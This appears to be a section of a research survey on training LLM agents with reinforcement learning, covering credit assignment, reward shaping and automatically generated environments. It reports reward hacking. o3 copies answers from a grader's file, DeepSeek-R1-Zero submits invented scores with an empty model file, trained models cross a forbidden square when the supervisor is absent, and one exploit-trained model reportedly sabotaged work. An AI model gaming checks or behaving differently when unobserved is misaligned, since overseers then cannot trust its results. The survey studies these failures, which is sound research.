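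A *restart* resumes the task from a saved point partway through an attempt. If a developer restores the same state many times and changes only the next action, the difference in average reward is an unbiased estimate of that action's effect. The developer creates the matching states, so the method doesn't depend on separate attempts reaching the same state by chance. VinePPO does this for mathematics, where restoring a state mostly means giving the partial solution back to the model.

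Agents require much more computation. Running eight continuations from every step of a 200-step attempt takes about 160,000 steps. If the original attempt took eight hours, that is more than 6,000 agent-hours to assign credit to the steps of one attempt. The estimates would still be rough, since a success rate of 50 percent measured with eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

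Branching takes less computation. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes Tree-GRPO, in which several attempts share their early steps and then split. If the eight attempts at the kettle task split after step 3, they take 59 steps in total instead of 80, and the results of the eight choices at step 4 can be compared directly. Splitting later saves more steps but gives no information about the decisions made before the split. Several other 2026 methods in the survey address where to branch and how to compare the branches.

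The environment also has to allow restarts. Zhang warns that giving a model the same text again does not restore the files, login sessions and running programs from the original attempt. Starting a fresh container or browser can take seconds to minutes. Generated environments have an advantage because a developer who controls the whole simulation can save a copy of it.

### How far the evidence reaches

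Nearly all these results come from short tasks and small models. ALFWorld experiments usually stop an attempt after 50 steps and WebShop experiments after 15. Most of the models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest, in the Self-Credit experiments, has 32 billion. The questions in those experiments take enough searching to fill the model's context, but according to Zhang's survey, researchers have tested credit assignment methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns. Zhu and colleagues report that their agent finished all the attempts for an update in about three minutes.

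None of the papers discussed here shows a gain on tasks that last hours. The methods could help more on such tasks, since giving every step equal credit gets noisier as attempts grow longer. But they could also stop working, because matching states become rarer, restarts take more compute, and a model has to judge a much longer record.

Comparing the methods with one another is difficult even on short tasks. The following results all start from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

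| Paper on | ALFWorld, group comparison | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, group comparison | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 77.6% | 90.8% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| Rewarded self-assessment | 83.6% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Scores for plain group comparison differ between papers by about ten points on each test, which is as large as many of the claimed improvements. For example, HCAPO's 73.8 percent on WebShop is higher than the 66.1 percent for group comparison that Tan and colleagues copied from the GiGPO paper, but lower than the group comparison score in Zhu and colleagues' table.

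GACA's headline result has the same problem. GACA scores 96.9 percent on ALFWorld, 24 points above the 72.8 percent that its paper quotes for group comparison. But in the paper's own set-up, a model trained with only the attempt advantage reached 85.9 percent. At least 13 of the 24 points therefore seem to come from something other than step-level credit.

Training length is one likely cause. GraphHCA's models trained for 150 updates, those in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) for 250, and GACA's for up to 300. GACA's smaller model had reached 92.2 percent on ALFWorld after 150 updates, but the paper reports the version from update 275, which scored best in evaluations run every five updates. Picking the highest of about 60 noisy scores inflates the result. Some newer WebShop results also use a limit of 30 steps instead of 15.

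Few papers measure how much results vary by chance. Zhang examined 27 papers on agents or groups of agents and found that only 9 reported repeated training runs. The spread reported for GACA on ALFWorld comes from testing one trained model three times, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

The comparisons within a single set-up are more reliable, and they favour adding step-level credit on tasks where states recur. They don't show whether a developer with a fixed amount of computing should use it for precise credit or for more attempts. GiGPO and GraphHCA need almost no extra computing, but restarts use computing that could go to new attempts. Zhang found no systematic study of this choice and guesses that precise credit becomes the better use of computing as tasks get longer. Testing that guess with eight-hour attempts would take more than 150,000 agent-hours for a single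 run of 150 updates with 128 attempts each.

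## How the two problems combine, and whether they limit automatic generation

Identifying which steps earned a reward only helps if the reward is correct. Developers can reward each stage of a long task so that the model can learn more from every attempt, but each stage then needs its own check, and the model can exploit any of those checks. Rewarding only the final result leaves one check to protect, but a single reward for hundreds of steps gives little information about which steps helped.

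Suppose each check has a 22 percent chance of accepting an exploit, the rate Zeng and colleagues found for command-line tasks. A task with one check is then sound 78 percent of the time, but if flaws are independent, all the checks in a five-check task are sound only 29 percent of the time. Checks that share a setup tend to share flaws, so the true figure for five checks is probably between 29 and 78 percent.

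An exploit in one stage earns only part of the reward, but training can still reinforce it. Developers have the most reason to add step rewards to tasks where nearly every attempt fails. On those tasks, comparing attempts within a group magnifies small differences between failures. If the other attempts earn nothing, an undeserved 0.05 for one stage counts as much as a full point would, as with the bonus for "silver".

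### Long tasks favour exploits

Rewarding only the outcome doesn't avoid the problem, because longer tasks are harder to complete honestly but many exploits are no harder to carry out. The table assumes a model that gets 99 percent of its steps right and can't correct its mistakes, and a check that passes 2 percent of failed attempts regardless of task length.

| Steps in the task | Honest solve rate | Honest share of passes |
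|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 72% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 25% |
| 700 | 0.09% | 4% |

A model that can pass by overwriting a test file in five commands needs the same five commands in every row.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often 13 finished models take such shortcuts. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing lost records. Thaman planted no exploits but followed the common practice of leaving some of the grader's files where the model can read them. In one task, the model had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found one of the grader's indexes, and copied the answer from it in two calls.

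The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same pretrained model but learned mostly by imitation, had a rate of 0.6 percent. The two models' later training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

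Thaman also made a harder variant of each task, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls, up from 12.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
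| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually.

The evidence on length itself is weaker. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven, each task needing the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common up to four, and much more common at five, after which the rate levelled off. But the fifth task in each family is also the first that the grader scores on hidden data, so the model can't check its own work. Thaman thinks this explains the jump. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five is about five chains out of 65.

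The most common kind of exploit was faking or skipping an intermediate stage. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, which only tested for three scores and a model file, and submitted invented scores with an empty file. A process reward that checks whether each stage has produced a file would be open to the same exploit.

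### Step rewards that change the goal

Step rewards can also fail when every check works as written. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes training a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the program rode in circles when it was rewarded for getting closer to the goal. This happened because riding away carried no penalty.

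Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards are safe from this. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising the state is. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. A step that raises the potential earns reward, and a step that lowers it again costs as much as the model gained. With no discount (γ = 1), the extra rewards over a whole attempt add up to

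[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = Φ(final state) − Φ(*s*₀)

because everything in between cancels. If the final potential is always zero, every attempt from the same starting point receives the same total, −Φ(*s*₀). The extra rewards therefore can't change which policy earns the most. The result also holds with a discount. Ng and colleagues proved the converse too: without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of step reward can guarantee this.

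In the DeepChem task, a developer might set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.3 once the model has reproduced the bug, and 0.6 once it has found the faulty function. Each of these two steps adds 0.3 to the reward. Submitting ends the attempt and returns the potential to 0, which subtracts 0.6, while a correct repair adds 1. The total is 1, the same as with only an outcome reward. A model that reproduces the bug and then gives up gains 0.3 but loses it when the attempt ends.

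*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. This makes the method attractive for automatic generation, because a language model can write the potential, and its mistakes may slow training but can't turn a bad policy into the best one.

#### Why most process rewards have no such guarantee

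Most process rewards let the model keep what it has earned for partial work. The reward that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use for generated websites is based on changes in progress, which stops a model from collecting points in a loop, but an unfinished attempt keeps up to 0.5 points. Suppose one strategy completes the task a quarter of the time, earning 1.5 points, and otherwise achieves nothing. Ignoring the small penalties, it earns 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 points on average. A strategy that never completes the task but always meets 80 percent of the conditions earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, so training would favour it.

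Rewards that a language model writes have similar faults. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that its generated rewards leave out the discount and include extras such as penalties for standing still. Giving a bonus once per milestone prevents loops but can still change which attempts score best, and giving one at every step can teach a model to put off finishing. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known systems that use language models to write rewards, can also change the best policy when the language model gets the reward wrong.

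Process reward models, which score how good each step looks, also let a model raise its reward by padding an attempt with extra steps if training sums the scores. An attempt with five steps at 0.9 and one disastrous step at 0.1 gets 4.6, while a clean solution with three steps at 0.9 gets 2.7. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work that identifies this summing as a main cause of hacking with process reward models. In that work, using the lowest score instead of the sum greatly reduced the problem. In the example above, the padded attempt would then get 0.1 and the clean one 0.9.

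#### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if the final check accepts an exploit, that policy may use the exploit. This guarantee also applies to the best policy, which training may never reach.

The method also has no effect on ordinary group comparison. If training compares attempts by their total undiscounted reward, the extra rewards shift every total by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Shaping can help only if the training method credits steps separately, and even then it mainly provides a head start. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value.

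If the potential equals the true chance of success, each step earns the change in that chance, which is the credit a perfect critic would assign. So a developer can give credit to steps without creating a new goal for the model. But the guarantee holds only if partial work earns no lasting reward, and such reward is often the reason for adding step rewards to a very hard task.

### Precise credit for a faulty reward

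Credit assignment methods estimate how much a step contributed to the reward, whether or not the reward was deserved. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of passing the DeepChem task honestly and then replaces the test with one that always passes. Its chance of earning the reward rises to 100 percent, so a perfect critic would give that step an advantage of 95 percentage points, probably more than any honest step would get. Ordinary group comparison would instead spread the credit over the whole attempt. Better credit assignment should therefore teach a model an exploit faster once the model has found it.

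*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested whether finer credit assignment might instead prevent reward hacking. It used the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017 in which a player moves around a grid. Some puzzles have two scores, an *observed reward* used for training and a *hidden reward* that measures what the designers want.

One puzzle, Boat Race, is a small version of the CoastRunners problem. The player is supposed to complete laps, but the observed reward comes from entering squares marked with an arrow in the right direction. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters by group comparison, and the models learned to step on and off a single arrow. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on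 the puzzle and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Because the two strategies earn almost the same observed reward, training put little pressure on the smaller models to switch to completing laps.

In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square that the player should avoid. A supervisor punishes the player for crossing it but is not always present. The trained models took the short route, even when ordinary group comparison was replaced with GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models never trying the safe route, so GiGPO had no safe steps to compare with the unsafe ones. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result.

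The reward itself is an even more basic obstacle. When the supervisor is absent, the safe route takes longer and earns less, so accurate credit assignment would discourage it. The experiment supports the view that credit assignment can't correct a bad reward, but it is narrow. Çağatan and Zhao compared the two methods on only two puzzles, this one and another in which the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The prompts also left out the goal, which a normal task would state. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 without training.

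Finer credit could still help against exploits that a detector has found, because a developer could penalise only the steps that contain the exploit.

### One judge for reward and credit

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) combined a judge's reward with credit for individual steps. Their agent, Faraday, receives a published paper with one figure removed and has an hour to reproduce that figure. It has 27 billion parameters and can delegate programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. A program can't easily score this work because the original experiments often need far more computing than the agent has, so a good attempt has to scale them down sensibly.

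The judge is also GPT-5.5. It gets up to ten minutes to read the full record of the attempt, inspect the code and run it again. It then scores five qualities, including whether the agent tested what the paper describes and whether it cheated. The average of the five scores is the reward. The judge also gives each turn a weight for how much it mattered, and training uses

advantage of a token = weight of its turn × advantage of the attempt

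The weights average 1 over all tokens in the attempt. If an attempt has one turn of 100 tokens and another of 300, and the judge rates each token in the short turn three times as important as each token in the long one, the weights are 2 and about 0.67. Their sum over all tokens is 2 × 100 + 0.67 × 300 ≈ 400, which equals the number of tokens.

The weights divide up credit that the attempt has already earned, so a high rating from the judge doesn't add reward. This avoids much of the conflict between step rewards and exploits. The weights also seem to have kept training stable. When Falck and colleagues removed them late in training, the reward collapsed after about 50 updates. They show only one such comparison, so it isn't clear how reliably the weights prevent a collapse.

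If the judge mistakes an exploit for good work, both the reward and the credit will still be misdirected, and this judge's rankings match those of experts only loosely. Agreement between the judge and experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 among the experts themselves (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). These figures are low partly because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. Two runs of the same judge agreed at 0.66, so the judge is more consistent than accurate. The team averages three verdicts to reduce noise, but this doesn't remove consistent errors, which a model can learn to exploit during training.

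Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent of tasks from fields it had not trained on, but the scores came from the same kind of judge. Experts also ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 blind comparisons, all from cases where the judge had put it clearly ahead. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging whole attempts afterwards may give a model a less fixed target to game than a predefined check does, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown this at scale.

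### The case that these problems limit automatic generation

A faulty task wastes more computing the longer its attempts are. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu used this to argue against cheap tasks in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025), where they expected attempts to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At that length and $15 per million tokens, a group of 64 attempts costs $480. Using the task five times costs $2,400, which is Mechanize's estimate of its lifetime computing cost.

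Mechanize predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. It also expected them to move away from procedurally generated tasks and towards full-time experts who spend months on the work. Mechanize sells environments, so it would benefit if developers agreed.

The calculation supports spending on quality, but it doesn't show that the money must go to people. If computing costs $2,400 per task, lowering the share of worthless tasks by ten percentage points saves $240 per task, so any method that achieves this is worth up to that amount. Automatic hardening costs about $1.65 per task. But hardening can't make a dull task instructive, and Erdil and colleagues worried as much about low variety as about faulty rewards.

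Ryan Greenblatt made a different argument in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), responding to people who expected a sudden jump in AI progress once developers had good environments. In one version of this view, models would soon reach a threshold at which they could build the environments themselves. Greenblatt thought that models would still struggle to build good environments mostly alone, and saw no reason to expect a threshold. He expected the benefit to arrive gradually, because models would help people with parts of the work long before they could do all of it.

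In a footnote, Greenblatt guessed that a model would probably need to complete 24-hour tasks with at least 80 percent reliability to do the whole job, since a good new class of environments might take human engineers a few days to build. Greenblatt expected models to reach that level in "maybe like 3 years", or around 2028.

#### Can faults compound?

A more pessimistic argument is that faults could build up from one generation of models to the next, because models trained on faulty tasks might be worse at writing and checking new ones. They might write tests as careless as the ones they learned to pass. They might also have learned to satisfy checks without doing the work well, and could do the same with the several checks that a generated environment has to pass.

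A simple model shows when this would get out of hand. Suppose that a share *x* of one generation's tasks is faulty, and that the share in the next generation is

*a* + *bx*

Here *a* is the share of a soundly trained model's tasks that would be faulty, and *b* is how strongly faults in training carry over to the tasks a model writes. If *b* is below 1, the overall share of faulty tasks settles at *a* / (1 − *b*). With *a* at 5 percent, it settles at 10 percent when *b* is 0.5 and at 50 percent when *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the share keeps rising until nearly every task is faulty.

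Independent review makes a large difference. EvoEnv's three reviews caught 88 percent of faulty environments. At that rate, only 12 percent of faults reach training, and the share settles below 1 percent even with *b* at 0.9. But this assumes the review stays equally good. If the reviewer learned from the same faulty tasks as the writer, it may miss the same faults, so the review may catch a smaller fraction of faults as the writer produces more of them.

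Nobody has measured *b*. *EvoEnv* gives some reason to think it can be low, because its model learned from its own environments for 100 rounds and still improved on outside tests, though the run was short and the model was small. However, the Anthropic model that learned to use exploits also tried to sabotage work, and a model like that could write bad environments on purpose. The model in *LegoEnv* earned more and more reward in generated environments without improving elsewhere, which a developer could mistake for progress.

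Developers can limit compounding by keeping some evidence outside the loop, such as repairs that programmers made to real software, exploits that people invented, and tests that no model in the loop has written or seen. The argument is strongest where developers have none of these.

### What has happened since

By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents doing research work inside the company completed without help 46 percent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

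Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Building an environment takes both kinds of skill, because an agent has to notice when something looks wrong and write complicated software that works. Neither figure measures environment-building directly, but together they suggest that agents may be better at monitoring environments than at writing the hardest ones.

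#### Scoring the 2025 predictions

Mechanize was partly right about prices. Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. That is well above the price of a cheap task but below Mechanize's figure of "a few thousand dollars", though prices may have risen since the interviews.

The prediction that developers would move away from generated tasks looks wrong so far. Microsoft built the twelve Echoverse applications with agents, and automatic generation has become a large research field. Frontier developers don't publish what share of their tasks they generate, so they may still rely more on experts than the published research suggests. Erdil and colleagues had in mind large numbers of similar tasks that each take little work, but the methods have changed, and agents now write, test and repair individual environments. Their claim that quality matters has held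 up well, as the gains from repaired websites and deeper environments show.

Greenblatt's prediction that help would come gradually has held up better. People supervised the agents that built Echoverse. At Anthropic, people decide what to do about environments that the automated review flags. Falck and colleagues generated Faraday's 310 tasks automatically from 100 papers but inspected every task by hand, and after 635 rounds of training they still had to correct the captions in 17 percent of tasks. EvoEnv's model works alone, but its environments are short Python programs that generate puzzles.

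It is too early to judge Greenblatt's guess about 2028. Progress looks at least as fast as Greenblatt expected, since agents already often finish day-long tasks, though their success rate may be well below 80 percent. Greenblatt's main claim, that better environments wouldn't push progress above its trend, is hard to judge because nobody has separated the effect of environments from the effects of larger models and more computing.

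### Slower training or no training

There is strong evidence that these problems both slow and distort training. They slow it by wasting attempts and making credit assignment noisy, and they distort it by rewarding exploits, which several models have learned.

The much stronger claim that the two problems prevent automatic generation from working would mean that further generated tasks no longer improve a model at any reasonable cost. In CodeGym, Echoverse and EvoEnv, training on generated environments improved the models on tasks outside the training set. More than a tenth of the environments that Anthropic was using in spring 2026 needed attention, and the company still produced some of the strongest models of the year. *LegoEnv* is the clearest case in which training on generated tasks brought almost no benefit, and even there the cause could be those particular tasks.

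The two problems most plausibly prevent automatic generation when tasks are too long for the model to finish and have results that a program can't check. Such tasks don't meet the requirements of the main remedies. Hardening requires a model that can solve the task, most methods for giving credit to steps require a few successful attempts, and penalties require an honest solve rate above the detector's error rates. A developer can split the task into stages, but each stage then needs a check.

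These tasks vary by model, since a slightly more accurate model may finish tasks that were far too long for its predecessor. A model that can solve a task can also help make its check harder to exploit. Better models help less with tasks whose results nobody can judge reliably, because a more capable model can also produce more convincing wrong answers.
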